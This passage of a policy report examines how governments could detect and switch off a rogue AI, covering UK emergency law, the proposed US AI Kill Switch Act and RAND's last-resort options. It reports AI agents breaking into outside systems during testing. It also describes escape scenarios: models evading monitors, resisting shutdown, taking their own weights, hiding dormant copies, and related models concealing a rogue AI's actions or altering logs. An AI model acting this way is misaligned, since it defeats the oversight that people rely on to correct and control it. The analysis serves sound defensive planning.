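METR had much better access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For about eleven weeks it studied internal data and interviewed staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the details would help rivals go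 faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outside reviewers can therefore find weaknesses that a company has missed or understated, but they couldn't do this in an afternoon if they were starting from nothing. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company. These evaluators would already know the staff and systems in an emergency, and COBR could telephone them. Their contracts would have to let them speak to a government without first asking the company.

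### When experts disagree

Specialists can disagree widely about the speed of AI research. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's staff had some disagreements about the findings, and one of them, Ajeya Cotra, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

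Some disagreements are partly about wording. In October 2023 experts at the Government Office for Science considered it "highly unlikely" that AI would pose an existential threat, though they could not rule it out, City AM's *No10* reported. On the intelligence analysts' scale, "highly unlikely" means 10% to 20%, which is consistent with Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, although the phrase sounds far calmer than his warning. The government's scientists may have meant a much smaller number, but a minister could not tell from the phrase.

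Asking each expert for a number before the group discusses the question would expose such misunderstandings and stop the most senior person from swaying the others. The chair could then ask whether the remaining disagreement affects the decision. Two scientists may differ enormously on whether AI will threaten humanity by 2036 and still agree that an agent is running in a particular building tonight. If they disagree about something that does affect the decision, such as whether the AI has copied itself, ministers should hear both estimates and what evidence would settle the question.

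### Secret evidence and evidence held abroad

Much of the information British ministers would need is on American companies' computers, and the institute's access to American models has been unreliable. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release. The Trump administration then cut off access to Fable. Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that this caused "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States. In August a US Senate letter (2026) asked the administration to clarify its policy within 30 days.

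In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the administration had previously blocked all testing bodies outside the United States. The institute had tested Astra in September, so the block had either ended for OpenAI by then or never covered every model.

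A decision in Washington or San Francisco can leave Britain's main technical advisers without a model to study. An MP quoted by Westminster Brief has challenged the government's reliance on voluntary commitments through the institute. A company that can withhold a model in normal times could also withhold its logs in an emergency, when its lawyers would have more reason to be cautious.

Britain could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance with the developers and the US government what they would hand over in an emergency and to whom. The institute can also keep its past test results in Britain, so that they are still available if access stops again.

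Some evidence will still have to stay secret. METR's arrangement with Anthropic offers a partial solution, because METR could disclose whether its conclusions depended heavily on redacted material. Similarly, a security-cleared adviser in COBR could tell colleagues without clearance when a judgement relies on evidence they cannot see, and how much the judgement would change without it. Those colleagues would still have to trust the adviser, but they would know which judgements required it.

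Parliament has found it hard to question the institute itself. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### AI tools that miss things or take sides

Advisers would probably need AI to examine the evidence, because a large developer's logs are far too long for people to read. The government already uses advanced models to look for weaknesses in its own computers, and has found more than 400 flaws that way. But even a model that is good at finding flaws can miss important evidence in the logs.

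In July, Anthropic searched for intrusions by its own models and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company relied on an AI agent for the search, which missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth intrusion, dating from January. If ministers had asked Anthropic at the end of July whether there were any more cases, an honest answer of "none that we have found" would have falsely reassured them.

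Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known intrusions and no others of similar severity. Finding the known cases was some evidence that the method worked, but it didn't show how well the search would catch a different kind of intrusion. Anthropic published the result on 9 September, nearly seven weeks after its first search began.

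Claude was also examining the behaviour of other Claude models, and Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment. Using AI this way in an emergency would be risky, because a model closely related to the rogue AI might share its blind spots or, at worst, help conceal its actions. An AI that had entered the government's network might also alter the logs before any tool read them.

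Analysts could use models from at least two developers that didn't make the suspected AI, and run them on computers with no connection to the affected network. They could also hide invented intrusions in the logs to see how many each model finds. If a model missed three out of ten, nobody should tell ministers that the AI has gone just because that model found no trace of it. People would still need to read the original records behind any finding that might lead to a shutdown.

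## Who can order an AI or a data centre to be switched off

A developer can usually switch off its own AI faster than a government could force it to. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped its agents without waiting for an official order. Ministers would need legal powers if the company refused, disputed the danger or could not be reached. In Britain, the only existing power clearly wide enough to close a data centre immediately is the power to make emergency regulations, which the government did not use even during the Covid-19 pandemic. A bill now before Parliament would let ministers give companies orders on national security grounds, but the government has rejected a dedicated "kill switch" for AI.

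Officials could send a shutdown order to the developer running the model, the owner of the data centre, the company supplying its electricity or the network operators connecting it to the internet. Most laws apply to only one or two of these.

### Emergency regulations

Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make temporary laws without asking Parliament first if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, and new laws are urgently needed to deal with it. The Act defines an emergency as something that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries, damage to property, and disruption to money, food, water, energy, communications, transport or health services.

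An AI that threatened the water supply would qualify, even if the computers running it were abroad, because the Act covers events outside the United Kingdom. An AI that had only stolen military secrets might not qualify, because the security part of the definition covers only war and terrorism, and theft by an AI acting on its own is not obviously either. If it is neither, ministers would have to show that the theft put lives, property or an essential service at risk.

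The King normally makes the regulations by Order in Council, a formal order that he approves at a meeting of the Privy Council. If arranging this would cause serious delay, the prime minister, any secretary of state or the Treasury's commissioners can make them instead. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, usually the senior minister in the Cabinet Office, does not have this power. If the Cabinet Office led the response to a rogue AI, the prime minister or another minister with this power would therefore have to sign.

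The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. They can order a company to act, ban an activity, and allow officials to confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. They can also let a minister give orders orally. A minister could in principle make regulations at midnight and then telephone a data centre to order it to close, or have officials destroy the servers that held a copy of the model. The Act sets no waiting period, so the delay would come mostly from drafting the regulations, much of which lawyers could do in advance.

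The minister must declare that the regulations are appropriate, proportionate to the emergency and compatible with human rights. Regulations cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act. Anyone who disobeys them faces at most three months in prison or a fine, which may not deter an executive in California. The Civil Contingencies Act also requires ministers to appoint a coordinator for every region the regulations cover, which suits a widespread emergency such as a flood better than the closure of one building.

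Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. They lapse sooner unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. If Parliament is in a long recess, it has to return within five days. The courts can strike the regulations down, so a data centre's owner could ask a judge for an urgent hearing. The owner would have to obey in the meantime unless the judge suspended the order.

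Under the Act, regulations count as necessary if relying on existing law would risk serious delay, if checking whether it applies would take too long, or if it might not work well enough. Ministers could cite these grounds if a company objected that they should have used their ordinary powers. This helps with a rogue AI, because lawyers could argue for days over whether those powers apply.

### Cutting off the power or the internet

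Ministers already have powers over electricity, but Parliament designed them to maintain supplies. The Energy Act 1976 lets the government regulate or prohibit the supply and use of electricity while a special Order in Council is in force. Unless the order is made to meet Britain's international obligations, it requires an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies. Under section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989, the secretary of state can direct licensed electricity companies, after consulting them, to take particular steps in a civil emergency, which the Act defines as one likely to disrupt electricity supplies.

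Both laws might therefore allow ministers to disconnect a data centre if an AI running there were attacking the grid. If it were attacking hospitals or banks, the legal basis would be doubtful, and ministers would be safer making emergency regulations. Cutting the grid supply might not stop the AI, because large data centres have batteries and diesel generators, which someone would have to go inside and turn off.

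The Communications Act 2003 is better suited to a fast-moving emergency. Under section 132, the secretary of state can require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network or service. The minister must reasonably believe that this is necessary to protect the public from a threat to safety or health, or in the interests of national security. The company can object afterwards. The minister could probably use this power the same day to stop network operators from connecting a particular data centre to the internet. That would isolate an AI without switching it off, and would also cut off every other customer in the building. The Act does not clearly cover the data centre itself, unless its owner also provides communications services.

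### Directions under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government has admitted that its powers over other companies are weak. In a policy paper updated in March 2026, *Power to direct regulated entities*, it concluded that it would have no legal power to order British water, energy or transport companies to act if hostile hackers hid inside their networks, as Chinese state hackers had done in the United States.

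Clause 43 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would fill this gap. The secretary of state could give a direction to a company that the Bill regulates, such as the operator of a large data centre or an electricity company, if an actual or threatened compromise of its computer systems created a risk to national security. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate.

A direction could require a company to disable equipment. An MP tried to add this to the Bill in February, but Narayan, the minister responsible, replied that clause 43 already covered "removing, disabling or modifying goods or facilities" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026). He added that the Bill's list of possible requirements was deliberately incomplete, so that ministers could respond to new kinds of threat. A minister could therefore probably order a data centre to switch off some or all of its machines,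 although the government has not given this as an example.

The minister would normally have to consult the company first, but could skip this if consultation would harm national security. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of £17 million or 10% of its turnover, whichever was higher, and up to £100,000 a day if it continued. The company could seek judicial review, in which a judge considers whether the minister acted lawfully but does not reconsider whether the data centre was dangerous. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a fuller right of appeal to a tribunal against penalties and enforcement decisions, following a recommendation from the House of Lords Constitution Committee.

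The power was designed with hostile states in mind, and it may not fit an AI that behaves like an ordinary customer. Suppose an AI agent rented computing power in a British data centre and used it to attack a hospital. The hospital's systems would be compromised, but the data centre's might be working perfectly. The Bill's definition of a compromise includes unauthorised "exploitation" of a system, so ministers would have a good case if the agent had used a stolen account, but a weaker one if its operator had paid for the computing power.

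By early September the government had proposed extending these powers. Its amendments, in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would let ministers direct otherwise unregulated companies that carry out essential activities or supply essential goods or services. Ministers would first have to name the companies, or describe the kind of company, in regulations. In an urgent case they could make these regulations without Parliament's prior approval, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them.

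A second set of amendments would create "vendor-related directions", which would let ministers order an essential service to stop using a particular supplier's products, wherever the supplier is based. Ministers could tell British power companies and banks to disconnect from a model running in California, but they could not use this power to switch the model off. In many emergencies, disconnecting would be almost as useful as a shutdown, and it would not depend on an American company's cooperation.

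The government also wanted the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster to be able to give directions. Without this change, the Cabinet Office could lead the response to a rogue AI and still have to ask another department to issue the order. The abolition of DSIT in July had already caused concern about who would be responsible for the Bill. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons warned that the abolition raised "practical questions about continuity" in the team working on the Bill.

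None of this would help tonight, because the Bill is not yet law and the power also needs secondary legislation.

### Alex Sobel's "last-resort" power

Some MPs thought the Bill should deal with AI more directly. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a new clause, NC12, with the support of 11 other MPs from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, worked with him on it. The clause, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the secretary of state power to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system in it. The power would not have existed until ministers made those regulations.

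To use the power, the secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised and that an AI running in a data centre had caused or contributed to this. The compromise would also have to pose a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. It would not matter whether the AI was acting on its own or on a person's instructions, which is sensible because officials are unlikely to know this on the first day.

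Operators of data centres used for AI would have had to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, set up secure channels for receiving the minister's order, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, a data centre could not reopen until its operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime. If ministers reasonably believed that an operator was committing this offence or was about to, they could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves.

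The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown and try to arrange a debate in each House. The text guarantees operators written notice and a High Court application only when officials step in to enforce the rules, and the notice would come after the officials had acted. The court could cancel or change what they had done, or order compensation. An operator that had only received a shutdown order would probably have to rely on judicial review. Computer Weekly described broader protections, reporting that operators would receive as much notice as possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court.

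The clause would also have missed some of the most worrying cases. It covered only AI systems available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, so it would not have applied to a model that a developer was still testing. OpenAI's agents, for example, were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argued that the power would help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, but on a plain reading it would not apply until the developer had made that AI available to others. The clause also required an actual compromise, so an AI that had made a credible threat but had not yet broken into anything important would not have triggered it. Clause 43, by contrast, covers threats too.

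MPs debated the clause on 16 June 2026 but did not add it to the Bill. In the House of Lords, Clement-Jones then proposed his own emergency power to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. He called it a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it compromised critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The article also included the criticism that this power would not be enough, because British firms would also need to rely less on foreign technology.

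### Why the government refused

The government rejected the proposal in September 2026, arguing that the systems would remain available abroad. This is a serious objection to relying on a British off switch alone. Most of the leading models run on American computers, and closing a data centre in London would do little to stop an AI running in Texas.

The possibility that copies of an AI would survive elsewhere is not a strong reason for having no switch at all. If an AI were using machines in Britain to attack British hospitals, closing the data centre would take those machines away and might buy time. Sobel told *The Telegraph* that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts", and called the gap between such threats and the country's preparedness untenable (ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). Miotti argued that Britain is not truly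 sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on a threat within its own borders. This narrower argument does not depend on the comparison with nuclear weapons.

A better argument for ministers would have been that they can already close a data centre using emergency regulations. Sobel's clause would still have been useful, because a minister cannot create secure telephone lines, trained staff and tested switches overnight. An operator that had never practised a shutdown might take hours to work out which machines to turn off, and might corrupt customers' data in the process. Ministers may not need a new shutdown power to make operators prepare, however. The Bill already lets them set security and resilience requirements for data centres, which could probably include emergency exercises.

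The proposal's critics also have reason to worry about mistakes. In the June debate, Sobel himself quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation". A minister who closed one over a false alarm might disrupt payments, hospital appointments and thousands of businesses that had nothing to do with AI. Switching off a single AI system would do less damage, so a good law would make ministers try that first where possible. Sobel's clause offered both options without ranking them.

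A switch could also attract attackers. The chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy said in the same debate that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Any switch that lets ministers turn off a data centre remotely could let a hostile state, or the rogue AI itself, do the same to a hospital's computers. However, the clause did not require a remote switch. A much less hackable arrangement could satisfy it, such as an engineer with a printed procedure and a secure telephone.

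A government could also deliberately abuse the power to order a shutdown. Sobel's definition of an AI system was broad enough to include the software that recommends videos or ranks search results, so a government that disliked what people were reading might try to describe a social network as an emergency. That would be difficult because the power requires a compromised computer system and a catastrophic risk, and the seven-day report would expose the abuse.

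Clause 43 has weaker safeguards against secrecy. Ben Spencer, the opposition's technology spokesman, asked how Parliament could examine a direction that ministers had withheld on national security grounds, and suggested that they report it to the Intelligence and Security Committee. Narayan at first assured him that there would be scrutiny, but wrote nine days later that laying copies before Parliament was the government's "default position", with exceptions allowed on national security grounds (TheyWorkForYou). A confidential report to the committee would have placed little burden on ministers and made the power easier to trust.

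By December the government had agreed to a clause on incidents involving AI agents, but that clause lets it gather information, not switch anything off. Some MPs, including Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, were calling for a dedicated AI safety law. Reynolds, the business secretary, replied that the most advanced AI comes from the United States and then China, so this was "not something any one country could pass a law for". Nation.Cymru reported that he preferred preparedness, work with partners and more British AI companies. He was talking about regulation in general and compulsory testing, not a shutdown power. His argument applies less well to the latter, because switching off machines in Britain would need no cooperation from foreign developers.

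### The American AI Kill Switch Act

Members of the US Congress have proposed giving the order to the developer instead. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The draft is dated 13 July, so they had started it before the incident became public.

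The secretary of homeland security would give the order, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but the bill doesn't require their agreement. The president would have no formal part in the decision.

Only large commercial developers and operators would have to obey. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. These conditions would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, but not a university, a well-funded company that had not yet started selling its model, or a data centre owner that only rented out the machines. The secretary could change the definitions by rule each year.

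The trigger is wider than in Sobel's clause. The secretary could act once an AI had done any of the following outside structured testing:

- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- hidden its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- acted in a way its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million of damage
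- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting hold of its own model weights without permission

The last of these requires no damage, so the secretary could step in early, but only after the event had happened. A warning that an AI was about to escape would not be enough unless the AI had already done something else on the list.

The exemption for testing is more troublesome. It is meant to let companies look for dangerous behaviour without risking a shutdown order. But OpenAI's agents were being tested when they entered Hugging Face, and so were the Claude models in the intrusions that Anthropic found. A company could argue that the exemption covered these cases. The government would reply that a test no longer counts as one once the agent breaks into somebody else's computers. The bill's definition of "red-teaming" does require a controlled environment,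 but the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined. Congress could easily settle the matter by limiting the exemption to behaviour that stays inside the test.

Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down completely. In an emergency, the secretary's order would have to be proportionate. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. An earlier version might, for example, keep a hospital's software working while engineers dealt with the dangerous one. Sobel's clause had no comparable requirements.

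After receiving an order, the company would preserve the model weights and records of its activity, warn affected users and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check compliance themselves, visiting the site if necessary. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Keeping the order in force puts safety ahead of the company's business, which is reasonable when each hour may matter. It would be harsh on a company that turned out to be innocent, because the bill does not provide compensation.

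The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident to the department, compared with 24 hours for the most dangerous incidents under California's law. The secretary could therefore have the power to stop an AI within minutes but might not learn of an incident for two weeks.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a way to stop systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The bill is still a proposal, and if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

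### What the US president can already do

The president has strong emergency powers, but none was written for an American AI running in an American data centre.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the US president block transactions and freeze property after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and a foreign country or national must have an interest in the property. The president could use the Act to stop American cloud companies from serving a foreign group that was running a rogue AI, but it would be a poor basis for an order to a domestic developer whose model had escaped.

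Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the US president close radio stations and other wireless transmitters in a national emergency. To close facilities for wire communication, the president must proclaim a war or a threat of war. Data centres mostly depend on cables, so the stricter test would probably apply. An administration might describe a rogue AI as a threat of war, but the courts have never considered such a claim.

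The Federal Power Act offers the fastest route if the electricity grid is in danger. Once the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can, without notice or a hearing, order grid companies and others to take emergency measures. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it. A cyberattack on the grid can qualify as an emergency, but the law refers to a "malicious act", and nobody has tested whether an AI acting alone can commit one. As in Britain, the purpose must be to protect the electricity supply, so the secretary could not use the law to cut off a data centre merely because an AI there was attacking banks.

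In practice, a president would probably call the company's chief executive first, and most executives would cooperate. The legal gap would matter if the executive thought the president was mistaken or was using the emergency to punish the company for political reasons.

### The European Commission's power over models

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also demand safety measures if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a risk to the whole Union. These demands are formally "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

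The European Commission's power is more like a recall of faulty cars than an emergency stop. The Commission may discuss the problem with the company before making a demand, and the law sets no special timetable for cases that need action within hours. The law applies to models on the European market, so it probably would not cover a model that an American company was still testing internally. It also gives the Commission no authority to close a data centre. That decision would belong to the member state where the data centre is located, because each country remains responsible for its own national security.

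### The powers compared

| Authority | Trigger | Speed | Appeal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK emergency regulations: the King, or a senior minister if time is short | Urgent threat of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in war or terrorism, security | Same night, if lawyers have a draft ready | Courts; Parliament must approve within seven days | No equipment or drills in place beforehand |
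| UK electricity laws: secretary of state | Emergency affecting electricity or fuel supplies | Hours, after consultation or a special order | Judicial review | Doubtful unless the AI threatens energy supplies; backup generators |
| UK Communications Act: secretary of state, through Ofcom | Threat to public safety, public health or national security | Hours | Company can object afterwards; judicial review | Isolates the AI but leaves it running |
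| UK clause 43 directions: secretary of state | Actual or threatened compromise of a company's systems that risks national security | Fast, if the minister skips consultation | Judicial review | Not yet in force; may miss an AI that pays for its computing power |
| UK clause NC12 (rejected): secretary of state | Compromise involving AI that poses a catastrophic risk | Fast, because operators would have practised | High Court for enforcement action | Misses models still in testing and threats not yet carried out |
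| US AI Kill Switch Act (proposed): secretary of homeland security | Specified dangerous behaviour that has already occurred | Fast, after consulting two other officials | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court; the order stays in force while the secretary reconsiders | Unclear for agents that escape during tests; does not reach data centre landlords |
| US trade powers: president | National emergency with a substantial foreign source | Same day | Federal courts | Poor fit for an American company's own model |
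| US communications powers: president | War or threat of war for cables; any national emergency for wireless | Same day | Federal courts | Cables need the stricter test |
| US grid powers: energy secretary, after a presidential declaration | Attack on the grid, or imminent danger of one | Immediate, without a hearing | Federal courts | Only protects the electricity supply |
| EU AI Act: European Commission | Breach of the rules or serious risk from a model on the market | Probably days or longer | EU courts | No emergency timetable and no power over data centres |

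## When the AI has spread or is in another country

Closing a data centre ends a rogue AI emergency only if the AI is running nowhere else. Another copy could be running on rented machines, because cloud companies sell computing power by the hour. The customer, the machines and the model's developer may be in three different countries. Chinese companies, for example, can rent advanced chips in data centres outside China. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this further on 16 November 2026, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times.

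Most leading models run outside Britain. Smith notes that the country has no developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones. An AI that threatened British hospitals would therefore probably be outside British jurisdiction, and the government rejected a kill switch for this reason.

### One site or many

If the AI is at a single known site in Britain, ministers can use their domestic powers, and the main danger is that they act too late. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable AI has escaped but still depends on computers that somebody can identify. A shutdown order is most valuable during this window, because a day later it might remove only one of several copies.

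If the data centre is in another country, only its owner, the developer or the host government can switch the AI off. In the meantime, Britain can defend itself by blocking traffic from the data centre and taking threatened systems offline, as the Department for Work and Pensions did in November. This gives Britain more time, but a capable AI could send its attacks through computers in a third country.

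If the AI is running at many unknown sites, governments won't know whom to order to shut it down. Gruetzemacher imagines a "swarm" of copies spread across cloud services and household devices. Each copy might be fairly unsophisticated, but removing them all would be like removing a computer worm that kept changing its methods. Governments would need cloud companies and internet providers in dozens of countries to search at the same time, and to keep searching after the attacks stopped.

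Officials may not know whether the AI has spread or is in another country. After finding one site, they should assume there could be others until records of data leaving it suggest otherwise.

### RAND's options of last resort

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways the United States, acting alone and at short notice, might try to stop an AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer expects to be better whenever officials know where the AI is.

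| Option | Intended effect | Likely reach | Cost to people and services | Vermeer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space damage the electronics and power supplies that the AI needs | Very uncertain; roughly 150 explosions to affect a tenth of the world's land strongly | Massive damage to electricity and communications, and a risk of nuclear war | Probably not viable |
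| Internet shutdown | Copies of the AI can no longer spread or coordinate | Partial, and perhaps temporary | Severe disruption to finance, public safety, traffic control and industry | Very hard to do, and would not remove the AI |
| AI tools | Software uses up the rogue AI's computing power, or finds and deletes it | Potentially every computer the AI has entered | Less destructive, but the tools could themselves escape control | Relatively promising, but highly speculative |

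The electromagnetic pulse might do more harm to people than to the AI. Buildings weaken the pulse, about tenfold if they have metal walls and no windows, so a data centre could survive while the power grid around it failed. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. Vermeer gives no estimate of deaths, but Gruetzemacher warns that widespread shutdowns of power and other critical infrastructure could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Other nuclear powers would also see what looked exactly like a first strike, and might retaliate before anybody could explain.

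An internet shutdown sounds more practical, and the United States has one advantage in attempting it. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the root servers of the internet's address directory have their headquarters there, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The directory turns website names into numerical addresses. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

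Stopping the traffic itself would be harder. Most of the companies that run the internet's backbone are probably outside the United States. The internet also has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables might interrupt most traffic, though satellites and private links would remain. One of the busiest exchange points is in London, so Britain would probably have to take part. The shutdown would also leave everyone trying to coordinate the response without the internet.

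The AI tools come in two forms. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter might have a decisive advantage, because a government could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scavenge for machines. However, the restrictions that kept the hunter under human control might also stop it from winning, and if a government removed them, the hunter could go rogue too.

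Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, even in combination, which makes preventing such a crisis more important. He also argues for planning with other countries beforehand. The options look so bad partly because he assumed that one country had to act alone and immediately. Governments that had already agreed on a plan could close many individual sites at once, with far less damage.

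### Containment, neutralisation and resilience

Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, fits such measures into his two steps of containment and neutralisation. Containment would target the five things an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. He would use hunter/killer software mainly for neutralisation, because software cannot cut off an AI's electricity or network connection as quickly as an engineer can.

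Neutralisation may take much longer than containment. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI that leaves a dormant copy of itself by hiding pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a small program that follows the news and reassembles the AI when governments lift their restrictions. The surest remedy would be to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment. He doubts that any government would do this unless the incident had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

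Governments can start work now on the third part of the framework, resilience. Some of this work would make an AI easier to stop. Power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that no software can override, and robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation. The rest would help a country survive its own countermeasures, for example by securing supplies of food and medicine. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown because they would expect it to do less harm.

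He suggests that a government use a severe measure only when the incident has become about as damaging as the measure would be. This is a useful check against overreaction, but it could encourage ministers to wait. They can estimate the damage from switching off a region's networks fairly well, but an AI's worst damage may still be to come. They would do better to compare the harm the measure would cause with the harm they expect if they do nothing.

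The framework's response plan covers only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible. Ministers are unlikely to know at first whether control can be regained, so they would have to act as if it can.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not address international coordination, but notes that no country could manage a widely distributed AI without getting help from other countries or violating their sovereignty.

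### Asking another government to switch it off

If an AI attacking British hospitals were running in Virginia, the quickest step would be to call the developer or the data centre's owner. Meanwhile, the NCSC could contact its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the AI Security Institute could call its counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the company refused to act, the foreign secretary or the prime minister would have to raise the matter with the US government. Making all these calls at once would be sensible, because a president who hears from the British government will want to know what American experts think.

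Technical specialists can often work together when diplomats cannot. Chatham House, an international affairs think tank in London, cites the 2017 response to WannaCry, malicious software that disabled computers in British hospitals and many other organisations. Experts in different countries worked with one another directly, outside the constraints of normal diplomacy. Chatham House recommends that allied countries set up rapid-response teams through the existing network of AI safety institutes, whose staff already test models together.

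The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime also requires each member country to keep a contact point open around the clock, and members can ask one another to preserve computer records quickly. Britain and the United States belong to it, but China and Russia do not. The convention is meant for criminal investigations, so it could help to save a rogue AI's logs but would not oblige anyone to switch the AI off. Since 2024 the United Nations has kept a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents, which officials could use to find whom to call in Beijing.

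The host government could refuse to close the site, hand over logs or let British experts examine the machines. It might have good reasons, such as a suspicion that Britain had misread the evidence, or hospitals of its own that depend on the same data centre. It might also lack the legal power to act, as an American president might. Under voluntary norms that a group of UN experts agreed in 2015, states should respond to appropriate requests to stop malicious cyber activity on their territory from harming another country's critical infrastructure.

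Britain would be more likely to succeed with a modest request. A government that would not close a data centre on Britain's word alone might agree to pause one customer's machines for six hours and preserve their contents. If it refused, Britain could share more evidence, ask allies to apply pressure, or cut its own connections to the site. Destroying the data centre by force would be a much more serious decision.

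### Crisis lines and the US–China channel

The best-known crisis line links Moscow and Washington, which set it up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In 2013 the two governments also agreed to exchange messages about cyber incidents through the centres they already used for nuclear notifications. If the other side answers, such lines let governments correct a dangerous misunderstanding quickly.

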